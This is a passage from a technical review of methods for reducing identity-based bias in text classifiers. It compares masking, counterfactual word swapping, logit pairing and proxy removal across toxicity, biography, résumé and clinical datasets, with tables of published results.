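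| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the original network flagged one of these harmless sentences and the masked network flagged four. As in the toy corpus, the masked network learned to treat the placeholder as a sign of toxicity, scoring it 0.54 on its own. The masked network still flagged fewer harmless comments overall, so these bare sentences exaggerate the harm from masking, but sentences like these prompted this line of research. Augmentation kept the scores for "Jewish" and "Muslim" low but did little to lower the score for "gay".

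### Logit pairing

Logit pairing uses the same swapped copies as augmentation, but not as extra examples to classify. Let g(x) be the logit of a text x, the total that a classifier computes before converting it to the score f(x). Training then minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ (average over x′ in Φ(x) of |g(x) − g(x′)|)

where both sums run over the training texts, J is the ordinary training error and Φ(x) is the set of swapped copies of x. The second sum grows whenever a swap moves the logit, whatever the label. To save computation, Garg and colleagues estimated the average from one random copy of each comment.

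The toy corpus has 100 comments with "gay", of which 60% are toxic. As the logit for "gay" rises, the training error changes at a rate of 100 × (score − 0.60). The penalty applies to all 200 comments with "gay" or "straight", so it rises at a rate of 200λ. The two rates cancel when the score for "gay" is 0.60 − 2λ. The same reasoning gives a score of 0.10 + 2λ for "straight".

| λ | Score with "gay" | Score with "straight" |
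| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.125 or more | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A strong penalty therefore gives the same scores as masking and two-sided augmentation, but a developer can also choose a weaker one. When Garg and colleagues set λ to 0.05, the counterfactual gap on harmless comments fell by half and both group gaps shrank. This light penalty beat augmentation on every measure in the two tables of gaps except the one for generated toxic sentences, where the two were almost equal.

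With λ = 5, logit pairing had nearly the same gaps as masking, including the larger gap in true positive rates. But an identity word on its own got an average toxicity score of only 0.12, compared with 0.54 for the placeholder used in masking. The toy calculation doesn't predict this difference. With logit pairing, the network's internal representations of the identity words became very similar but not identical (their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rose from 0.25 to 0.87). Relying heavily on the words would magnify the remaining differences and so increase the penalty, which may explain the lower score. A masked network has no comparable penalty for relying on its placeholder.

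None of the methods reduced the gap much for the 12 held-out terms. Masking left it almost unchanged, and logit pairing with λ = 5 reduced it by 16%. Garg and colleagues count this as an advantage of logit pairing, though it is a small one compared with the 99% reduction for the listed terms.

### The toxic comments that logit pairing lost

To find out why the fairer networks missed more abuse, Garg and colleagues compared the λ = 5 network with the original on toxic test comments that contain identity terms. The original network caught 83 comments that the new one missed, and the new one caught 20 that the original missed. One of the researchers then checked each of these comments for an asymmetric counterpart, and found one for 27 of the 83 lost comments and for none of the 20 gained.

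Garg and colleagues conclude that asymmetric pairs explain a large part of the loss. These pairs account for 27 of the 83 lost comments, about a third. Without them, the network would still have lost 56 comments and gained only 20, so something else must explain most of the decline. Many of the 56 may have been borderline cases that the original network flagged because an identity word pushed the score above 0.5. If so, a lower threshold would recover some of them but also produce more false alarms.

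They also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, so that the network could still treat "that's so gay" differently from "that's so straight". This didn't work, as the counterfactual gap for the 35 terms on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029 with λ = 1. The penalty had made the representations of the identity words alike, and the network used the same representations in toxic comments.

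### Hateful posts from Stormfront

Wadhwa and colleagues ran the same three methods with their longer word list, which also contains pairs of countries and politicians. They used two datasets, the public release of Wikipedia comments and a far smaller set of Stormfront posts, with 1,914 for training and 478 for testing, half of them hateful. Their version of logit pairing can apply one penalty for swapped copies and a second for masked copies. Each penalty has a strength of 1 in the tables.

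| Wikipedia comments | Toxic comments detected | Harmless comments passed | AUC | Counterfactual gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No method | 82.7% | 92.6% | 0.959 | 0.0084 |
| Masking | 82.6% | 92.2% | 0.956 | 0.0000 |
| Augmentation | 85.2% | 91.4% | 0.957 | 0.0045 |
| Logit pairing, swapped copies | 78.0% | 93.6% | 0.954 | 0.0016 |
| Logit pairing, swapped and masked copies | 73.3% | 94.6% | 0.949 | 0.0008 |

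Masking removed the whole counterfactual gap on the Wikipedia comments with almost no loss in performance, although Wadhwa and colleagues advise against it because it discards useful information. Logit pairing reduced performance much more. With both penalties, the network missed about 590 more of the 6,243 toxic comments but raised about 1,130 fewer false alarms among the 57,735 harmless ones. AUC fell by only one percentage point, so much of the change amounts to a higher threshold for flagging a comment.

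Their advice has more support from Stormfront, where identity words matter more to the task. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Stormfront posts | Hateful posts detected, of 239 | Harmless posts passed, of 239 | AUC | Counterfactual gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No method | 200 | 159 | 0.828 | 0.067 |
| Masking | 175 | 179 | 0.813 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 193 | 157 | 0.806 | 0.031 |
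| Logit pairing, swapped copies | 195 | 162 | 0.818 | 0.018 |
| Logit pairing, swapped and masked copies | 188 | 162 | 0.811 | 0.012 |

Masking missed 25 more hateful posts than the original network did and correctly passed 20 more harmless ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only one percentage point, from 75.1% to 74.1%. Kennedy and colleagues found the same trade-off when they deleted identity words from posts on Gab. Augmentation caught more hateful posts than masking did, but it did slightly worse than the original network on both hateful and harmless posts.

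Masking had a slightly higher AUC than augmentation on Stormfront and a slightly lower one on Wikipedia. A difference of 0.007 on 478 posts could easily be chance. The augmented training sets also contained some masked copies, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't measure any gaps between real posts about different groups.

On Stormfront, logit pairing with swapped copies only gave the best trade-off between the counterfactual gap and accuracy. It cut the gap by 74%, missed five more hateful posts and passed three more harmless ones. But it is easy to set the penalty too high. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised both penalties to 5, the gap almost disappeared, but AUC fell to 0.654 and accuracy to 60%. The same strength did not visibly lower AUC in Garg and colleagues' study, which had more than 80 times as much training data and a task that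 depends less on identity words.

### Rewritten biographies

A word list can't change the subtler ways a text reveals gender. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *What Changed?*, therefore compared deletion with an unusual kind of augmentation, in which a three-step program rewrites whole biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset.

1. A neural network converts the biography into a list of numbers that represents its content.
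2. A mathematical edit changes how those numbers encode gender.
3. A second network turns the edited numbers back into text.

The experiment compared three ways of editing the representations of biographies. LEACE erases gender by changing the representations just enough that no linear classifier can tell men's biographies from women's. MiMiC converts representations of one gender into those of the other, so that women's edited biographies have the same average representation as men's and vary in the same ways. MiMiC+ then moves each representation further towards the typical one for the other gender.

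The rewriting is imperfect. LEACE often mixes pronouns. For example, one rewritten biography of a yoga teacher begins with "he" and ends with "her". MiMiC+ overuses stereotypical markers of the new gender. The third step also loses information even when the second changes nothing. In a control experiment, a classifier trained only on reconstructed biographies, with gender unedited, was 81.5% accurate, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals.

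The main experiment trained occupation classifiers on top of RoBERTa. For the augmented versions, the training data included both the original and the rewritten biographies. The gender gap is the root mean square difference in true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Training text | Accuracy | F1 | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original biographies | 86.42% | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Gender words deleted | 85.33% | 77.75 | 11.22 |
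| Originals and LEACE copies | 86.59% | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals and MiMiC copies | 86.12% | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ copies | 85.76% | 80.31 | 10.59 |

Avitan and colleagues write that the augmented classifiers were fairer than the one trained without gender words, but in their table only MiMiC+ left a smaller gap than deletion, while LEACE and MiMiC left larger ones. The mismatch seems to come from an earlier version of the paper, which has the same sentence but different numbers. In that version, the gap was 15.4 points for the original biographies, 11.9 after deletion, 13.7 with LEACE copies, 11.0 with MiMiC copies and 10.0 with MiMiC+ copies, so the claim held for both MiMiC and MiMiC+.

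In both versions, LEACE copies give the highest accuracy and the least improvement in fairness, and MiMiC+ copies give the smallest gap. In the later version, MiMiC+ is both more accurate and fairer than deletion. Deletion lost 0.36 percentage points of accuracy for each point it took off the gap, compared with 0.18 for MiMiC+ and 0.14 for MiMiC. In the earlier version, all three lost between 0.12 and 0.13 points. The evidence that augmentation loses less accuracy than deletion for the same reduction in the gap therefore depends on the later results, but neither version shows it losing meaningfully more.

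Augmentation also had the advantage of more training text. Avitan and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the originals plus reconstructions with gender unedited, so the extra text alone might account for some of the rise in F1. The results also provide little evidence about ordinary word swapping, which changes much less of each biography. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on this dataset, swapping gender words reduced BERT's group gap by 13%. In Avitan and colleagues' experiment, MiMiC+ reduced the gap by 26% and deletion reduced it by 21%.

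### Larger language models

Editing only the training text is less effective for pretrained models, as Jentzsch and Turan found with their film review classifiers. Newer work on large language models compares deletion and augmentation on the text being classified. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1.5 billion to 12 billion parameters on biographies of attorneys and paralegals.

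The researchers built training data in which one gender made up 95% of one occupation and 5% of the other, so gender strongly predicted occupation. They reversed the pattern in the 582 test biographies, so a model that relied on gender would usually be wrong. Claude Opus then edited each test biography. In the removal condition, the trained model scored a version without references to gender. In the averaging condition, it scored a male and a female version, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Averaging is the nearest equivalent of CDA for a developer who can't retrain the model.

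The table includes calibration error, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Some models learned to predict both the biographies and the labels during fine-tuning, and others only the labels.

| Treatment of the test text | Text and labels: AUC | Text and labels: calibration error | Labels only: AUC | Labels only: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
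| None | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.378 | 0.506 |
| Gender removed | 0.919 | 0.079 | 0.942 | 0.117 |
| Plain average | 0.913 | 0.176 | 0.945 | 0.151 |
| Weighted average | 0.930 | 0.051 | 0.814 | 0.229 |
| None, but balanced training data | 0.938 | 0.067 | 0.945 | 0.078 |

Without edits, the models ranked the biographies worse than chance. Removal and plain averaging both brought AUC to within 0.03 of the AUC of models fine-tuned on balanced data, and their AUCs differed by less than 0.01.

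Matton and colleagues show why the rankings should be so similar. If gender is unrelated to the rest of the biography within each occupation, a well-trained model's logit is the sum of a term for the evidence about the person's work and a fixed amount for gender. Removal replaces the gender term with a constant, while averaging combines two scores that both rise with the evidence about work. Under both methods, a biography with stronger evidence that the person is an attorney always ranks higher. Real biographies don't fully meet the condition, because other words also reveal gender.

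The same argument explains why plain averaging is poorly calibrated. Suppose that the training data has equal numbers of attorney and paralegal biographies, that 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals are men, and that the description of someone's work makes it 90% likely that the person is an attorney. The model gives the male version of the biography a score of 0.994 and the female version 0.321. Their mean is 0.66, far below the correct 0.90.

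The weighted average corrects this by giving more weight to the version whose text the model assigns a higher probability. In the example, the right weights are 86% for the male version and 14% for the female one, which are the shares of men and women among such biographies in the training data. These weights give the correct result of 0.90. But the method works only if the model has learned how common the two kinds of biography are. Weighted averaging had the best calibration for models trained on text and labels, but did much worse than removal for models trained on labels alone.

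Matton and colleagues also tested the models without fine-tuning them on the skewed biographies. AUC was 0.762 with no edits, 0.785 with gender removed and 0.792 with plain averaging. These models depended far less on gender, so either method had less bias to correct. The large gains after fine-tuning reflect a 95% skew that the researchers created deliberately, and a developer with ordinary data should expect gains closer to the smaller ones seen without fine-tuning.

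## Whether other words still reveal the group

Deletion, masking and swapping change only the words on a list, and most texts contain other clues to the person's group. A biography that mentions "her husband" still contains "husband" after a program deletes "her". A clinical note that mentions a hysterectomy is almost certainly about a woman, and so is a résumé that lists a degree from Wellesley, a women's college. A tweet in African American English can suggest its author's race without naming any group. These clues, called proxies, aren't on the usual lists of identity terms, but a classifier can use them in much the same way.

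Proxies limit both methods because they stay in the text after deletion and appear in both the original and the copy after swapping. Suppose 2% of the biographies that mention Wellesley belong to surgeons. CDA adds a copy of each biography with "she" changed to "he" and the occupation unchanged, so the share is still 2%. The copies weaken the link between "Wellesley" and "she", but "Wellesley" is as strong a sign as before that someone isn't a surgeon.

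A developer can add the strongest proxies to the list, but many weak ones together can reveal as much as a strong one. Suppose each of 100 words occurs in 30% of women's biographies and 20% of men's, independently of the others, and there are equal numbers of women and men. A program that checks for only one of these words can guess the person's gender correctly 55% of the time. With 25 of the words it is right 72% of the time, and with all 100, 88%.

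Some proxies are also evidence about the label. For example, "hysterectomy" may help a program identify a patient's condition. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that women and men may specialise in different parts of the same occupation, in which case some words that reveal gender also describe the work.

### How well a classifier can guess gender

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), Parasurama and Sedoc studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched men's résumés with women's that showed similar experience, education and skills, which left 348,000. They then trained two classifiers to predict the applicant's gender, first a bag-of-words model and then BigBird, a neural network designed for long documents. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

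| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC for gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Bag of words | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Bag of words | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Bag of words | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Bag of words | 0.75 |
| The same items | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.72 |
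| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.54 |

The words most strongly associated with women in BigBird's predictions included "ballet", "wellesley", "grace" and "hopper", the last two probably from a conference for women in computing named after Grace Hopper. Those associated with men included "eagle", "scout" and "forklift".

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict which applicants the firms called back. They could remove more than 10,000 words, lowering the gender AUC to about 0.7, before the screening model's performance suffered. But they didn't retrain BigBird after removing its most revealing words. A retrained classifier could have used other clues, so the last three rows may make the résumés look more neutral than they were.

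Neutral replacements can become proxies for gender too. In *Bias Aware AI*, Saran and George rewrote biographies and obituaries with neutral titles, pronouns and nouns, and changed each subject's name to "This person". They replaced "actress" with "performer", which a bag-of-words classifier then treated as a sign of a woman. In New York Times obituaries, "air" was one of the strongest signs of a man. It was part of "air force" in 42% of its uses in men's obituaries and 5% in women's.

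After all the rewriting, BERT still identified the gender of 96.4% of the people in the obituaries, 87.7% of those in one set of Wikipedia biographies and 88.2% of those in another. These figures are high partly because most of the people were men, so always guessing "man" would be right for 82%, 70% and 83% of them respectively. LLaMA-2, a general language model that Saran and George used without further training, scored 82.8% on the last set, no better than always guessing "man".

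Some leakage is unavoidable. *TaCo* (2023) reports that occupation alone predicts gender correctly for 62% of the people in Bias in Bios, so a classifier that gets every occupation right must reveal at least that much. Leakage that distinguishes women from men in the same occupation is more worrying. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this too, as their classifiers predicted gender correctly for about two-thirds of scrubbed biographies even with women and men balanced within each occupation.

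### Gendered words in clinical notes

Deleting a short list of words can seem to work much better than it does. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) removed 20 gendered words from about 1,300 clinical documents and trained two models to guess each patient's gender. One was BERT, and the other was Clinical BERT, a version with further training on clinical notes. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

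MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here T and F stand for true and false, and P and N for positives and negatives. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. If there are as many women as men and the classifier is wrong equally often on both, a score of 0.88 means it is right 94% of the time.

| Text and training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
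| Original text, one epoch | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 20 words removed, one epoch | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 20 words removed, ten epochs | 0.88 | 0.56 |

After a single epoch (one pass through the training data), removing the words seemed to have hidden gender completely, but after ten epochs BERT had regained almost all of its original score. The settings that Minot and colleagues report imply one weight update for every 48 documents, so a single epoch probably gave BERT fewer than 30 updates. That was enough for it to learn to use "she" and "he", but not the less obvious clues.

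They then tried a more systematic method on MIMIC-III, a database of more than two million documents about 46,520 intensive care patients. They ranked every word by its frequency in women's notes and again by its frequency in men's notes. If a word has rank r_f in the women's notes and r_m in the men's, its contribution to the difference between them, called the rank-turbulence divergence, is proportional to

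| 1/r_f^α − 1/r_m^α |^(1/(α+1))

They set α to 1/3, which gives common words more influence than rare ones. A word that ranks 10th in one set and 1,000th in the other contributes 0.47, while one that ranks 10,000th and 1,000,000th contributes 0.08. The program deletes the words with the largest contributions first and stops when the deleted words account for a chosen share of the total.

This method finds proxies that a general list would miss. Flomax, a drug often prescribed for prostate problems, was the 11th most gendered word in the notes but only 10,891st in a similar ranking based on BERT's own word associations. The method also avoids some needless deletions. "Grandmother" ranked 4th in BERT's associations but 3,571st in the notes, because a mention of a grandmother is a weak clue to the patient's own gender.

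Deleting the 268 most gendered words removed 10% of the divergence and cut the score for predicting gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Deleting more words had little effect on the score until the deleted words accounted for almost 80% of the divergence, at which point it fell to about zero.

The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise the ten most common diagnoses. The 10% trim had little effect on most of the scores. For atrial fibrillation in men, for example, the score stayed at 0.48. Scores for six of the ten diagnoses did not drop notably until the trimming reached about 80% of the divergence, even though heavy trimming made many documents much shorter. At the heaviest trimming, most scores fell by between 5% and 40% of their original value.

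The exception was urinary tract infection, which the classifier could no longer recognise at all. Women made up 61% of the patients with this diagnosis, and the condition can appear differently in women and men, so some of the deleted words may have been medical evidence. The classifier's score was also already poor, at 0.23, so it could not fall far.

These results give good reason to use the data to choose which words to remove. They are weaker evidence that removing those words hides gender, because the gender classifier's score on the smaller dataset recovered strongly with more training. The score of 0.2 on MIMIC-III would be good evidence only if it stayed that low however long the classifier trained.

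### What remains when the listed words have no effect

When Chen and colleagues set a bag-of-words classifier's weights for the listed gender words to zero, the counterfactual gap disappeared but most occupations still had a group gap. Multiplying those weights by larger numbers widened both gaps, and multiplying them by negative numbers generally reversed the gaps' direction.

The gap between groups that remained after Chen and colleagues set the weights to zero must come from other differences between the biographies. They didn't retrain the classifier afterward, so it couldn't learn to rely more on the remaining words. De-Arteaga's attention analysis suggests that a retrained classifier would do so.

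Proxies can also offset the effect of the listed words. With the weights unchanged, Chen's classifier had a true positive rate 1.3 percentage points higher for female pastors than for male ones, yet changing the listed words from male to female lowered the rate for pastors by 8.8 points. Something else in the women's biographies must have helped the classifier recognise them as pastors. Removing the gender words could therefore widen the gap between female and male pastors, though for most occupations the group gap and the effect of changing the words favoured the same gender.

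### Masking the proxies as well

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, tried to find the proxies automatically. Their method, D-BIAS, looks for words that appear alongside identity terms more often than chance would predict. For a word w and an identity term a, it calculates

nPMI(w, a) = log[ p(w, a) / (p(w) p(a)) ] / (−log p(w, a))

where p(w) and p(a) are the frequencies of the two words and p(w, a) is how often they occur together. The result is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never do. D-BIAS masks the identity terms and every word whose highest score with any of them reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose by accuracy on held-out data.

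They trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments collected by Dixon and colleagues, then tested it on 89,000 template sentences and about 32,000 real comments. The false positive rates in the table are averages over the identity terms.

| Masked in training | Templates: accuracy | Templates: false positives | Real comments: accuracy | Real comments: false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 95.9% | 7.3% | 98.4% | 3.6% |
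| 30% of words at random | 96.0% | 7.7% | 98.4% | 4.9% |
| Identity terms | 95.8% | 7.7% | 98.4% | 3.4% |
| Identity terms and proxies | 96.6% | 1.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% |

Without masking, BERT flagged practically every harmless template sentence that contained "gay" or "homosexual". Masking only the identity terms didn't help. Masking the proxy words as well cut the false positive rate for "homosexual" to about 30%. The paper gives two rates for "gay", 38% and about 18%, both of which are more than 60% lower than without masking.

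Panda and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. BERT is pretrained partly by predicting hidden words from the words around them, which ties identity terms to the words that often accompany them. In the Wikipedia comments, the words most closely tied to "gay" included slurs and "sucks". If BERT learns that those words signal toxicity, it may also associate "gay" with toxicity, even though "gay" was masked during training. The same team had earlier found that scrubbing did reduce bias in models without pretraining.

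This failure applies only to scrubbing the training text. The template sentences given to BERT must still have contained the identity terms, because its false positive rates varied widely across terms, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Masking the terms in the templates too would have made the rates equal, though other words that act as proxies for the group in real comments could still cause bias.

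D-BIAS improved accuracy on the templates but lowered it on real comments from 98.43% to 98.05%, or about 120 more mistakes. Some of the words it masks are insults, which are good evidence of toxicity.

Masking proxies brought a smaller benefit on the biographies. Scrubbing cut the root mean square gender gap by 4.2 percentage points, from 14.5 to 10.3, and barely lowered accuracy, from 86.0% to 85.9%. D-BIAS cut the gap by another 1.5 points, to 8.8, but accuracy fell by about another 1.5 points, to 84.4%.

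### Dialect

Dialect is harder to remove, because it involves spelling and grammar as well as vocabulary. Removing identity terms or swapping "Black" for "white" leaves it unchanged. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether filtering the training data would help. They used 86,000 tweets, of which 32,000 were labelled toxic, and estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model.

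Their most effective filter kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a classifier to label correctly. The idea is that easy examples often have superficial clues, such as a swear word. They also tried correcting labels by using GPT-3 to translate African American English tweets into a dialect associated with white Americans, then changing a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier labeled the translation harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in African American English.

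To see whether the results carried over to actual authors, they ran the classifiers on 12,000 other tweets whose authors had reported their race.

| Training data | False positives, African American English | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tweets | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

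Filtering reduced false positives by 39% on tweets that mention minority identities, from 10.2% to 6.3%, but by only 19% on African American English. The difference in flagging rates between Black and white authors fell only from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points.

Correcting the labels reduced the difference between Black and white authors to 3.7 points. This comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average, but they warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English.

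### Whether partial removal is worth doing

A remedy can be useful even if it leaves some proxies behind. Scrubbing made the biography classifiers fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, so a recruiter who uses a scrubbed classifier will overlook fewer qualified people. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that in blind orchestra auditions, the sound of a candidate's shoes can reveal their gender even behind a curtain. Orchestras keep the curtain and also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take off their shoes.

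The remaining gap can still do harm, especially if organisations use such classifiers repeatedly. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which only the people a classifier correctly identified advanced, and the underrepresented gender's share fell with each round.

Debiasing may also help some members of a group and not others. UT Austin's *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases* (2023) describes later research by De-Arteaga on occupation classifiers adjusted to reduce gender bias. One classifier associated the word "empowerment" with women and was less likely to identify female surgeons as surgeons if they used it. De-Arteaga argues that such adjustments mostly help women who conform to the norms of the male majority. An average over all female surgeons can hide this difference.

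There is a strong case for removing the obvious words when they add little to accuracy, as in biographies, but removing them doesn't justify calling the edited text gender-blind. The case weakens as the list of removed words grows to include ones that help predict the label.

To measure how much information about the group remains in the edited text, researchers need to train a new classifier to predict the group from that text until its performance stops improving. They should balance the groups within each label, so that accuracy above 50% can't come from the label alone. They should also measure accuracy and the group gap on the main task, using the same text. De-Arteaga's test of scrubbed biographies comes closest, but it used a recurrent network from before BERT. A modern pretrained model would probably detect more clues, as BigBird did in the résumés.

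A model may contain information about gender without using it. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied this in a RoBERTa model trained on the biographies. They measured how much a program could compress a list of people's genders using the model's internal representations. A compression ratio of 1 would mean that the representations didn't help. They also measured the correlation between each occupation's gender gap and its share of women, then retrained only the model's final layer and measured the correlation again.

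| Training biographies | Compression of gender | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Undersampled to balance gender | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Undersampling seemed much better than scrubbing on this measure, but most of its advantage disappeared when the final layer was retrained. The information about gender was still in the model, and the new final layer could use it. Scrubbing had a smaller but lasting effect on the correlation. Developers who plan to reuse a model should therefore repeat the fairness tests after retraining it.

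## Whether a swapped sentence keeps its sense and its label

CDA can cause errors both by changing words and by leaving them unchanged. It assumes that a person could plausibly have written the swapped copy, and that the copy should have the same label as the original. Simple swapping programs often produce implausible sentences, especially with religion and age, though fixing these errors has so far raised classifier accuracy only slightly. Wrong labels are probably a bigger problem, mainly in hate speech detection, where whether a sentence is hateful can depend on the group it names.

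### What can go wrong

| Problem | Original | Swapped copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word missing from the list | "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself" | "Anthony discovered his passion for programming after teaching herself" |
| A word with several senses | "Masters of Accountancy" | "Mistresses of Accountancy" |
| Several linked words | "Christians go to church" | "Muslims go to church" |
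| A false statement | "The lady is pregnant" | "The man is pregnant" |
| Grammatical gender | "el ingeniero experto" | "el ingeniera experto" |
| An asymmetric pair | "that's so gay" | "that's so straight" |

*Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* reports the first two copies, which are real output from running Hall Maudslay and colleagues' swapping program on biographies. The Spanish phrase, which means "the skilled engineer", is from *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019). "Black" causes the same problem as "Masters", because a program that swaps racial terms will turn "black coffee" into "white coffee" unless it can tell the senses apart.

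A word missing from the swap list leaves some of the bias in place, much as a proxy does. "Herself" stays in both Laura's biography and its swapped copy, and "church" stays in both sentences if a program swaps only "Christians".

Swaps that confuse a word's senses or break the grammar mostly waste training. For example, no degree is called "Mistresses of Accountancy", so whatever a classifier learns from that phrase is useless on new biographies. A neural network that adjusts to many garbled sentences may also get slightly worse at interpreting normal ones.

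Swaps that make a sentence false matter when the label depends on whether the sentence is true. A comment's toxicity rarely depends on its truth, but a program that predicts diagnoses could learn incorrect medical associations from swapped notes that describe pregnant men.

Asymmetric pairs do the most direct harm, because the swapped copy has the wrong label. Suppose a corpus has 15 comments with "that's so gay", all toxic, and 15 with "that's so straight", all harmless. A classifier can get all 30 right. After augmentation, each phrase occurs 30 times, 15 times with each label, so the best toxicity score for both is 0.5. The classifier must then flag both phrases or neither, and gets 15 of the original comments wrong either way. Garg and colleagues found an asymmetric counterpart for 27 of the 83 toxic comments that the classifier stopped catching with logit pairing.

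### How often swaps fail in real text

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (December 2025) compares two ways of swapping words in a 50-million-token mix of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. The plain method changes each sentence about the larger group with a probability of 50%, using a random replacement of the same part of speech from another group's list.

The checked method first skips any sentence that contains a year or a political or historical word such as "senator" or "war", since swaps in these sentences tend to create false statements. A language model selects the replacement in 80% of cases, and the program picks one at random in the rest. Finally, a language model checks whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually sound, and the program rejects it if it fails either test.

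One reviewer judged samples of 100 sentences. In the table, "imbalance" is how far the groups' shares of all identity terms are from equal.

| Attribute | Correct decisions: plain | Correct decisions: checked | Sentences swapped: plain | Sentences swapped: checked | Fall in imbalance: plain | Fall in imbalance: checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 190,000 | 80,000 | 44% | 63% |
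| Age | 23% | 78% | 18,000 | 1,300 | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 6,100 | 1,200 | 47% | 7% |

The checks raised the share of correct decisions above 70% for gender and age, but more than half of the decisions about religion were still wrong. These percentages overstate the quality of the copies, because a refusal to swap counts as correct if the sentence was unsuitable for swapping. With the checks, the method swapped only 2% of the sentences about age, so many of its correct decisions there may have been refusals.

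Gender is easier to swap because pronouns are often incidental. "The engineer said she would review the code" makes just as much sense with "he". But people seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to what they are saying. One news sentence in the collection concerns a teacher who, according to her supporters, lost her job at a Catholic school after an obituary named her female partner. The plain method changed "Catholic" to "muni". The checked method changed it to "hindu", which describes a recognisable kind of school but still makes the report false.

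For gender, the checked method balanced the groups better even though it made fewer than half as many swaps. The plain method probably overshot. The text had about 592,000 male terms and 235,000 female ones, so turning half of the male terms into female ones would leave many more female terms than male ones.

The study further trained three language models, rather than a text classifier, on the gender-balanced text and tested them on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scenario. The largest, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 53.6% after training on unswapped text, 54.0% with plain swaps and 54.6% with checked swaps. For the two smaller models, scores with plain and checked swaps were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. A method that made the wrong decision for most sentences therefore did little visible damage to accuracy on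 this benchmark.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish and Hebrew, changing one noun can require changes to several other words. To make "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) about a woman, a program has to change it to "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Hebrew verbs also mark gender, unlike Spanish verbs, so the rules differ between languages.

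Zmigrod and colleagues rewrite such sentences in four steps.

1. Parse the sentence to find each word's dictionary form, its grammatical tags and the words it depends on.
2. Change the gender tag of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other tags have to change.
4. Put every word into the form that its new tags require.

The third step uses a probability model. Let m be the list of tags, T the tree of links between words, and p the parts of speech. Then

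Pr(m | T, p) ∝ Π φ_i(m_i) × ψ(m_i, m_j | p_i, p_j, ℓ)

where the product runs over every pair of linked words i and j, and ℓ is the type of link. The factor ψ is large when the two words' tags agree as the language requires, which the model learns from thousands of parsed sentences. The factor φ is above 1 if a word keeps its original tag and equals 1 otherwise, so the model changes as little as it can.

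Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. Excluding the nouns the researchers changed themselves, the program produced the right form for 90% of the Spanish words and 87% of the Hebrew ones, compared with 86% and 84% for a simpler set of hand-written agreement rules. The program still missed about a quarter of the Spanish gender tags that needed changing and more than a third of the Hebrew ones. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it may change "ingeniero" but not "escritor", because it can't detect that both nouns describe the same person.

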